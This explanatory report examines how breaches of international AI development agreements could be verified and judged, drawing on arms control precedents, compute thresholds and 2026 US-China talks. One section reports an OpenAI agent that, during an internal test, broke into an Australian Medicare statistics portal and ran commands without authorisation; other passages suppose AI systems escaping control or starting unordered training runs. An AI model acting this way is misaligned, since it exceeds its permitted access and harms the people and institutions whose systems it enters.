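# Who verifies and judges breaches of international agreements on AI development

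## What finding a breach involves and who can do it

In international agreements on AI development, states limit how they build advanced artificial intelligence or tell each other what they are building. The idea comes from arms control, where rival states have for decades capped or banned weapons they feared in each other's hands. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had no binding agreement of this kind in December 2026, but they had begun to talk, and researchers have drafted treaties that go much further than those talks. Under any such treaty, as in arms control, a party may break the rules, secretly or by accident, and someone must then work out what happened, rule on it and decide how to respond.

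A breach here means conduct by a party that breaks a rule of the agreement, whether or not the party intended it. Verification means gathering and analysing evidence on whether the parties keep the rules. It doesn't include judging, so a country can monitor its rival well and still have no agreed way to settle whether the evidence shows a breach. Within a country, police collect evidence and courts give verdicts. No such bodies exist between countries unless the countries create them, and in most two-party agreements they never do. Each party monitors the other, decides for itself whether a breach has occurred, and chooses its own response.

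### An invented case

The following case is invented. It allows a test of every arrangement on the same facts.

States A and B, rivals with large AI industries, have agreed to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP and to let each other monitor those runs. A large AI model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set those numbers in a training run, in which computers feed the model text or other data, measure how far its output falls from the target and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating these steps for weeks or months. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The agreement's figure of 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, is a compute threshold, meaning an amount of computation above which a rule applies.

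AI chips do this arithmetic. They are processors that perform enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. Analysts commonly compare chips with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. They convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power.

Now A notices a building in B that is missing from B's declarations. A's analysts estimate that it draws about 10 megawatts of electricity.

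Rough arithmetic suggests that ten megawatts is enough to matter. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so ten megawatts would power about 7,000 of them. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, though in practice they get perhaps 40% of that. Together the chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 3.6 million seconds, or six weeks. Newer chips do more work per watt and would get there sooner.

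So B could be carrying out a large undeclared training run in the building. B could also be using the same chips to answer customers' questions with a model that it trained elsewhere and declared properly, or the building may hold no AI chips. The rule applies to training runs, so an undeclared building is not a breach unless a large undeclared run takes place in it.

### Four jobs

Four tasks come between A's first suspicion of a breach and A's eventual response, and people in a dispute tend to treat them as one.

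Somebody has to gather evidence from satellite pictures, electricity data, records of chip sales and perhaps a visit. Somebody then has to turn the evidence into a finding, a statement of what happened that leaves open whether it broke the agreement. In the invented case, a finding might read: "The building holds 7,000 H100-equivalents, and between March and May they carried out 1.2 × 10^25 operations of training." The verdict is the ruling on whether the agreement was broken. The response comes last and can be anything from a private question to the end of the agreement.

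The difference between a finding and a verdict matters in practice. B may concede every operation in the finding but argue that the operations belonged to two separate runs, neither of which crossed the threshold. A and B would then agree on the facts but disagree about whether there was a breach, and further inspection could not resolve that disagreement.

With some weapons, finding the item comes close to proving a breach. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds a shell full of it is very close to a verdict. An inspector who finds 7,000 AI chips still knows almost nothing about whether there was a breach, because the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws this contrast between sarin and chips to show where arms control stops being a good guide.

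A finding may also leave open who is responsible for the act. Private companies build most advanced AI, and the owner of the building might have hidden the run from B's government as well as from A. Before A can hold B to account, it must establish that B is responsible for the run, a step called attribution. This requires different evidence from a count of chips.

### Who can hold them

A party can do all four jobs itself. It can watch from outside with its satellites, and it can send its own officials if the other side has agreed to admit them, which is called party-on-party inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The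 problem is that a party that does all four jobs judges its own accusations.

Alternatively, the parties can set up a joint commission of their own delegates, which discusses compliance and decides by consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union created one, the Standing Consultative Commission, under their 1972 arms agreements. Such a commission can hear one party's evidence and the other's explanation, and it can clear up misunderstandings before they escalate. But it cannot find a party in breach unless that party's own delegates agree.

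An inspectorate is a standing body of international inspectors who do not answer to any one party. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Inspectorates are best at gathering evidence and making findings. States have tended to leave the verdict to a political council, in which governments vote, and they may need a second council to decide on a response. Under the nuclear arrangements, IAEA inspectors report what they found, the agency's board of member states decides whether a country has failed to comply, and the board can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Alliances influence how governments vote, so a council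 may not declare a breach even when the inspectors' finding is sound.

A court can give a reasoned verdict after hearing both sides. But it has no satellites or inspectors of its own, and it depends on the states in the case, or on others, to carry out its orders.

In most governments, no single body has both the expertise and the authority to judge a breach. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with the power to make decisions. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most testing expertise in the government, but its arrangements with developers are all voluntary and it cannot stop a release. The security agencies have far more authority, but testing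 models is not their purpose. China also divides responsibility among many ministries and technical networks, and has no clearly empowered evaluator.

How much this gap matters depends on the rule. If A and B had promised not to build models with dangerous abilities, each would need skilled evaluators even to form an opinion about whether the other had kept its promise, and according to Asia Society, neither superpower has properly placed them. Counting chips and megawatts is much closer to what intelligence agencies already do. The invented agreement is based on an amount of computation, so it would be easier for the two governments to check than a rule about capabilities.

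### Why the parties hold the jobs by default

No international court has jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it. The International Court of Justice in The Hague is the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Under Article 36 of its Statute, it can hear a case if both states bring it there, if a treaty between them provides for it, or if both have accepted in advance the court's authority over disputes in general. Neither the United States nor China accepts that general authority. If the same is true of A and B, and their agreement has no clause sending disputes to the court, A cannot take B there over the building.

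Neither government seems inclined to change this. JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue 'peace declaration' at historic summit* reports that on 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders jointly declared that state consent and the immunities of officials were "of paramount importance". They were complaining about the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals and has no role in treaty disputes, so the declaration is evidence only of their attitude. But a serious AI court would need the consent of all three governments, among others.

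Inspectors face the same barrier, since no foreign official may enter B's building unless B has agreed to such visits. The Security Council comes closest to an exception, because it can order measures against a country that objects. But countries accepted that power when they joined the United Nations, and each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its use.

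If an agreement does not say who judges breaches, the parties do, because general international law leaves each state to assess its own legal position. When state A accuses state B of cheating, each decides for itself whether the accusation is right, and neither has a duty to accept the other's opinion. States rarely choose this arrangement, known as self-judgement, outright. They usually end up with it because they could not agree on an alternative.

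Arms control treaties with many parties have often left inspection to an organisation, while two-party treaties rarely have. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the Arms Control Agreement Database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They separated inspectors whom the parties send to each other from inspectors who belong to an organisation, whether the treaty created it or used an existing one. In two-party treaties, the inspectors came from the parties in 95% of cases and from an organisation in 4.9%. In treaties with many parties, organisations supplied them in 47.4% of cases.

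The paper attributes the difference to coordination, which is manageable for two parties but not for a hundred, and to credibility, since a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Both explanations are plausible, but the data cannot establish either. They come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and show only an association between the number of parties and the type of inspector. Other factors also vary with the number of parties. All ten clauses in the database that protect a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites, from interference are in two-party treaties, and the paper's examples are all American-Soviet. Some of the apparent pattern in two-party treaties may therefore be specific to treaties between Washington and Moscow.

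The percentages also don't measure how much cheating each kind of inspector caught. States' usual choice might be a poor one, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves propose a new inspectorate for an AI treaty with many parties. But the figures do support a reasonable first guess about a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, which is that it would not use outside inspectors, because nearly all past agreements between two states have not.

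### What the United States and China have agreed so far

They have agreed to talk, and to warn each other.

The first official talks on AI between the US and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the administration in Washington changed. Asia Society thinks this happened mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it without the backing of institutions with expertise in the technology and authority over it. That may be right, but a new president might well have dropped the channel whoever ran it.

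The present arrangements between the United States and China date from September 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later, President Trump received Xi at the White House, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

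*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese texts, which differ slightly. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text calls it AI and schedules the exchange "in November 2026". The difference doesn't matter here, but if an agreement had a threshold and a deadline, the parties could disagree about a breach solely because its two official versions differed by one preposition.

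The dialogue and the channel come with no verification or enforcement, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026). It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to become less opaque to each other, in the hope of avoiding a war that neither wants. States can drop such measures easily. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement of this type. The article does describe one use relevant to breaches, which is that once two rivals share expectations about normal behaviour, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

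The channel is for incidents, though, which are different from breaches. If an AI system in B escapes its developers' control and attacks computers in A, B may have an urgent reason to call A without having broken any promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. In terms of the four jobs, each party would volunteer evidence about itself, and nobody would be responsible for making a finding or giving a verdict.

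Opinions differ on how useful even that mechanism is. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times it does not need strategic trust to work, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubted that the two sides would use it effectively. His doubt has some historical support. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

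On 10 November, Bessent promised that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the November exchange was still pending, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Reports of the summit describe an understanding between the two leaders, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

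American and Chinese accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI differ. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to require human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, and to bar AI from acting autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts, and the Chinese one is much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described.

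On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, "the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. The two statements are consistent if he means a deal between the two governments with no international body involved. Outside inspectors have been rarest in deals of that kind.

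By early December, Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year, and their militaries were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in December, hopes to use it for an AI safety "pact" among many countries. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, reports that the pact would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it would take.

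The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to being a rule, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have yet to settle which operations count as "major" or how much human involvement is enough. Until they do, even a complete record of what both armies did would not establish whether either government had breached the understanding.

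## Writing rules whose breach can be recognised

When negotiators leave a word like "major" undefined, they put off the argument over what it means until one side has accused the other of a breach. The wording of a rule determines what the accuser must prove. Things an outsider can count, locate or measure are fairly easy to prove, but it is much harder to prove what a government intended.

### Objects and intentions

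In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The *SALT II Treaty* defines an intercontinental missile launcher as one whose missile has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental parts of the two countries. Some launchers looked alike, so a statement agreed alongside the treaty, given in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*, set a rule for whole types. If a country had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted as intercontinental. Neither side could escape the limit by claiming that a particular launcher had another purpose.

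Rules about location can also make a breach easier to recognise. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so the Soviet Union struggled to justify its radar at Krasnoyarsk, far inland.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This test of purpose, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, allows vaccine makers to carry on working and covers germs that nobody had heard of in 1972. But inspectors can't observe purpose directly. Another article in War on the Rocks borrows an example from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Convention still has no standing system of verification.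 The article attributes this partly to the technology and partly to ordinary disputes about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, so the wording of Article I can't be the only cause.

A treaty that simply banned "developing superintelligence" would have the same weakness. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a ban at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test for. So under their draft, any AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. An accuser would have to prove only that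 someone had exceeded the limits without authorisation, whatever the developer's motives.

The draft treats exceptions similarly, letting an international technical body authorise larger runs in advance for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Whoever judges an alleged breach can then check whether the party had a permit. If the text had exempted "medical" training instead, any accused party could have claimed a medical purpose.

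### Two SALT II rules that caused trouble

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as fuel flow and acceleration to the ground. This data, called telemetry, helped American analysts estimate what Soviet missiles could do. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty.

Under the exception, whether a breach had occurred depended on what the other side needed to see. An American official quoted in *SOVIETS PUSH TELEMETRY BYPASS* said that a test used about 50 channels of data, and asked how Washington could be certain that none of the channels the Soviets encrypted mattered for verification. Without the fuel-flow data, for example, analysts would struggle to work out a missile's range and weight. The Soviets could maintain that any given channel was irrelevant.

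SALT II's rule on encryption was deliberately vague. According to *SALT SHAKERS*, an article from the Reagan years, both superpowers wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and a more specific rule would have forced the United States to reveal what its intelligence services could intercept. Soviet encryption increased after 1981 and the Reagan administration protested, but the treaty did not list the channels that had to stay unencrypted. The START I treaty of 1991 was much clearer. It banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over its recordings. An AI agreement could likewise list the records that data centres must keep readable, rather than repeat the mistake of SALT II with a promise not to "impede verification".

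SALT II's other troublesome rule was precise. Each side could develop one new type of intercontinental missile. It could also modernise its old missiles if it kept the same number of stages and type of fuel, and changed the length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight (roughly the load a missile can carry, including its warheads) by no more than 5%. The Soviets had already used their one new type when they began to deploy the SS-25, which they described as a modernised SS-13.

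In October 1985, US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the Soviet deployment of the SS-25 missile an "unquestionable violation" of SALT II, and a Soviet spokesman replied that no deployment had breached the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*. American officials calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than that of the older SS-13. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, said they had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. *TWO STICKING POINTS OF SALT* reports that the Soviets wouldn't disclose either missile's specifications, so the Americans had to rely on watching test flights and intercepting telemetry.

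The two governments agreed on the 5% limit but not on the number it applied to. American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10%, twice the permitted change, according to *ANALYSIS AND COMPLIANCE ENFORCEMENT IN SALT VERIFICATION*. An error of that size would not by itself explain a 50% difference, but it would have hidden a smaller breach. Declared and inspected measurements of the SS-13 would have removed half of the dispute before anyone built an SS-25.

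### Counting operations

The earlier estimate for B's building used a simple formula:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds

On the same assumptions (10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% of peak), 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^25 in about 29 days.

An outsider may be able to estimate how many chips a building can power and how long they have been running. The share of peak speed the chips reach is harder to estimate, because it depends on the software and on how well the chips are connected, but it can determine whether a run must be declared. Over the same 29 days, 10,000 chips would perform 5 × 10^24 operations at 20% of peak speed and 1.25 × 10^25 at 50%. Only the run at 50% would have to be declared under the agreement between A and B.

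The parties must also agree on what counts as an operation. Chips can store each number with 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and they work faster with fewer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this definition leaves out most of the arithmetic in a modern training run, which uses 16 bits or fewer. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by converting everything to 16-bit operations or counting the operations actually performed, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to 8 bits.

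The choice of number format also changes how long chips take to reach a given FLOP total. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40%, the same chips would take about 18 days.

B might argue that it carried out two smaller runs instead of one large one. Whether this defence works depends on how the agreement defines a run. If the second run continued training the model from the first, B would be in breach under a rule that adds up all the training behind a model, but not under one that counts each run separately. Scher and colleagues count further training of a finished model, known as post-training, as a separate run and give it a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. This stops a developer from doing much more training on a model built before the treaty.

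### Choosing the number

Proposed thresholds differ greatly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or restricting AI development, four of which specify thresholds. These four are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three others from 2025: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table adds Miotti's 2023 treaty and shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold under the assumptions above.

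| Training FLOP | Time for 10,000 H100s | Ban above this level | Monitoring, regulation or licensing above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 4 minutes | | Miotti |
| 10^22 | 42 minutes | | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^24 | 3 days | Miotti; Scher and colleagues | |
| 10^25 | 29 days | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre |
| 10^27 | 8 years | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre | |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, largely because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues admit this and choose a low threshold for safety. Their ban, at 10^24 FLOP, would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation, which people can measure.

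The choice of threshold also changes how suspicious a building looks. The 7,000 H100s that A suspects B of hiding would need six weeks to reach 10^25. They would reach 10^24 in four days, probably before A could file a complaint. They would need more than eleven years to reach 10^27, so A could reasonably ignore the building unless it suspected that others were contributing to the same run.

Some drafts also limit computing speed, which is easier to check because it depends on the hardware, not how it has been used. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second and Aguirre for those above 10^18. Seven thousand H100s can perform about 7 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so B would need a licence under either proposal. Scher and colleagues set a much lower threshold, requiring governments to declare any connected set of chips with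 more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A and B should probably have included a rule of this kind. At present, A must show that a large undeclared training run took place inside the building. If B also had to declare large clusters, A would only have to show that the chips were there. The drawback is that B could then breach the agreement by failing to declare a cluster that only answers customers' questions. That seems acceptable, provided that the agreement treats an undeclared cluster less seriously than a secret training run.

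Any fixed computation threshold will let more capable models go undeclared as algorithms improve. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, and B could then build it in under four days on 10,000 H100s without declaring anything. B would have followed the rule, but A would not have been told about exactly the kind of model it wanted to hear about. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that thresholds will have to be lowered over time. They also warn that better chips, and methods of training over slow connections, will let developers fit the same amount of computation into smaller or more scattered sites.

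Scattered training raises another counting problem. Suppose three companies in B each take a copy of the same model, train it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and combine the results. No company has crossed 10^25 FLOP, but the combined model has had 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If the agreement counts by company or by building, there is no breach. Counting by model fits the agreement's aim better, but then A needs to know which companies shared their work, and chip counts won't reveal that. If one of the companies rents its chips in a country that never signed the agreement, some of the evidence will be there.

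### When a company's act is the state's

If B's army trained the undeclared model, B is clearly responsible. The law of state responsibility sets the general rules for when a state answers for an act, and it treats the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, as the state's own. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) cite Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility for this rule, and stress that it applies even when an autonomous system performs the act.

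Private companies usually fall outside Article 4. Under Article 8, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contra rebels. As Malik and colleagues explain, the court did not consider it enough to finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan its operation. By that standard, B would probably not be responsible for a company's secret run merely because it subsidised the company and bought its models.

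A treaty can set a different standard. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise private activities. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires each state to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids to states, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. The United States did this with a 1998 Act, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for controlling AI companies.

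Suppose a company hid the run from B's government. Under wording like the space treaty's, A would need to show only that the run took place and was a national activity of B. Under the chemical treaty's wording, A would have to show that B's laws or enforcement were inadequate, and B could have a good defence if it had inspected the company honestly and been deceived. Scher and colleagues would require each party "to not permit" prohibited runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, which leaves open whether a government permits something it hasn't noticed. The agreement between A and B is worse, because it requires them to declare "every training run" without mentioning companies.

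The space wording would suit an AI agreement better, because B can license, inspect and prosecute its companies and A cannot. B may sometimes have to answer for a fraud it could not have prevented, but the agreement can allow for that in the consequences it sets.

### Acts that nobody intended

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. It was looking for information about public spending on medicines during an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and found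 a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the agent had acted in "an accidental way" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). If that is right, someone gave the agent a harmless task and nobody chose the break-in. The published accounts also give no sign that American officials directed the break-in, so under the ordinary rules it would not count as an act of the United States.

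An AI agent with access to a large cluster might start a training run that no one had ordered, or let a declared run continue past its limit. Malik and colleagues point out that an autonomous system cannot form criminal intent, which makes it difficult to prosecute anyone. But international law does not generally require a state to have intended a breach, unless the rule in question does. If an agreement only banned states from "knowingly" conducting undeclared runs, a run started by an agent would not be covered, and a person who knew about a run could claim that they didn't. It is safer to leave intention out of the rule and consider it when deciding how serious the breach is.

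### What to settle before signing

The SS-13 case shows why an AI agreement needs a baseline. Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days to submit a register of its larger clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft also forbids them to split up clusters or rotate chips among sites to stay below the limit. With such a register, one party could compare what it finds in another with what that party had declared.

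The parties also need to distinguish between minor and serious breaches. War on the Rocks recommends that they agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. A late update to the register, a declared run that finishes 5% over its estimate and a secret run in an unregistered building all break rules, but only the last suggests that B is trying to deceive A. Useful measures of severity include how far the run exceeded the threshold, whether the site was on the register, and whether B stopped when A asked, all of which are easier to establish than B's motives.

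An exception for accidents should depend on similar facts, since any cheat can claim to have made a mistake. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers a prohibited run must halt and report it, and may resume it only with approval. The clause leaves open whether a party that reports promptly has still committed a breach. Treating the run as a minor breach would be sensible if the party stopped it, reported it before anyone complained and handed over the records.

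The reporting deadline has to be short. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 29 days later. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". An agreement could require a brief notice within a day or two and a full account later.

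Finally, the parties need a way to update the definitions. Miotti's treaty provides for a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds. Scher and colleagues allow the head of their technical body to change a threshold immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A party that benefits from an outdated threshold could therefore keep it in place. Negotiators could prevent this by having the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless both parties agree to stop it. They would also have to specify which threshold applies to a run already under way, or a run that began lawfully could be in breach when the threshold falls.

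## How rivals gather evidence about each other

Even with a well-written rule, A still has to find out what B's chips were used for. Rivals in arms control have gathered evidence by watching each other from outside and, less often, by sending officials into each other's territory. They developed both methods for missiles, which are much easier to recognise than a training run.

### Watching from a distance

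National technical means are a state's own tools for monitoring another country remotely, such as photographic satellites, radars and stations that intercept radio signals. The euphemism let the United States and the Soviet Union refer to spy satellites in their treaties without naming them. The American government did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from orbit until 1978.

Two promises protect this monitoring. In Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means, such as by jamming or blinding a satellite, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment, such as by covering a missile silo. Neither side had to change its existing construction or assembly practices, so a factory that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*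 notes that the SALT agreements contained both promises.

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to make some of its missiles visible to American satellites. For the treaty's first three years, the United States could ask up to six times a year for the Soviets to display the mobile long-range missiles at a base. The Soviets then had six hours to open the roofs of the sheds and bring the missiles out, and had to leave them in the open until twelve hours after the request.

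Copying the old ban on concealment into an AI agreement would achieve little, because even an ordinary data centre building hides the chips inside it. A more useful agreement would ban specific disguises, such as burying a large cluster, hiding its cooling equipment or drawing its electricity through a neighbouring factory.

Governments like technical means because they can use them without anyone's permission. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, as Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies and journalists could follow its progress. Talks on freezing nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman credit to the superpowers' better satellites.

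According to the Los Angeles Times, Gerard Smith, who negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for the United States, testified that he would prefer technical means to on-site inspection if he had to choose, because inspections could raise ambiguities. That preference makes more sense for missile silos, which a satellite can count, than for chips.

### Living at the factory gate

The INF Treaty eliminated the class of land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It gave each side three years to destroy its intermediate-range missiles and their launchers (Reagan Library, 1987). Satellites alone could not verify this, because the missiles were small and travelled on vehicles that could move at night.

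Votkinsk was especially hard to monitor. The plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, so the Americans had to check that everything leaving the plant as an SS-25 really was one.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's territory, starting thirty days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Soviets chose a plant at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Their inspectors examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented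 the INF Treaty*. The monitoring continued around the clock until 31 May 2001.

Inspections needed more than weapons experts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first American team at Votkinsk included linguists and treaty specialists, and a new team rotated in every 15 days for the first six weeks. Contractors from Hughes Technical Services joined them in August. At Magna, American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors everywhere. General Lajoie, who oversaw the American preparations, told the local press that the escorts were there "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

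Inspectors wrote each report in two originals, one for each government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. In a later dispute, both sides would have the same record of what the inspectors saw, even if they disagreed about what it meant.

Almost every inspection right under the INF Treaty was reciprocal, so whatever the Americans demanded at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, the Soviets could demand at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah. That gave each side a reason to keep its requests modest. It also meant that Hercules, a private company, had to admit officials of a hostile government because its own government had signed a treaty. American AI companies would be in the same position if Chinese inspectors came to their data centres, and they would have more to lose from what the inspectors remembered.

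The worst argument was over CargoScan, an X-ray machine that the American inspectors installed to see inside railcars without unpacking the missiles. The Soviets objected to how it would operate. After talks, the Americans made technical and procedural changes that kept the machine within the terms already agreed, and it was working by the end of March 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

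The inspectors at the gate could not watch production inside the plant, and they learned nothing about missiles that never left it. They also had no right to search the rest of the country for a secret factory. Coe and Vaynman report that American negotiators knew the Soviets could hide some violations under these rules but judged that the inspections would still reveal enough.

### Counting a sample

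Under New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, inspectors made short visits instead of living on site. Twice a year, each side gave the other a full count of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Every missile had its own identification number. Each side also notified the other when it moved or destroyed an item, and they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

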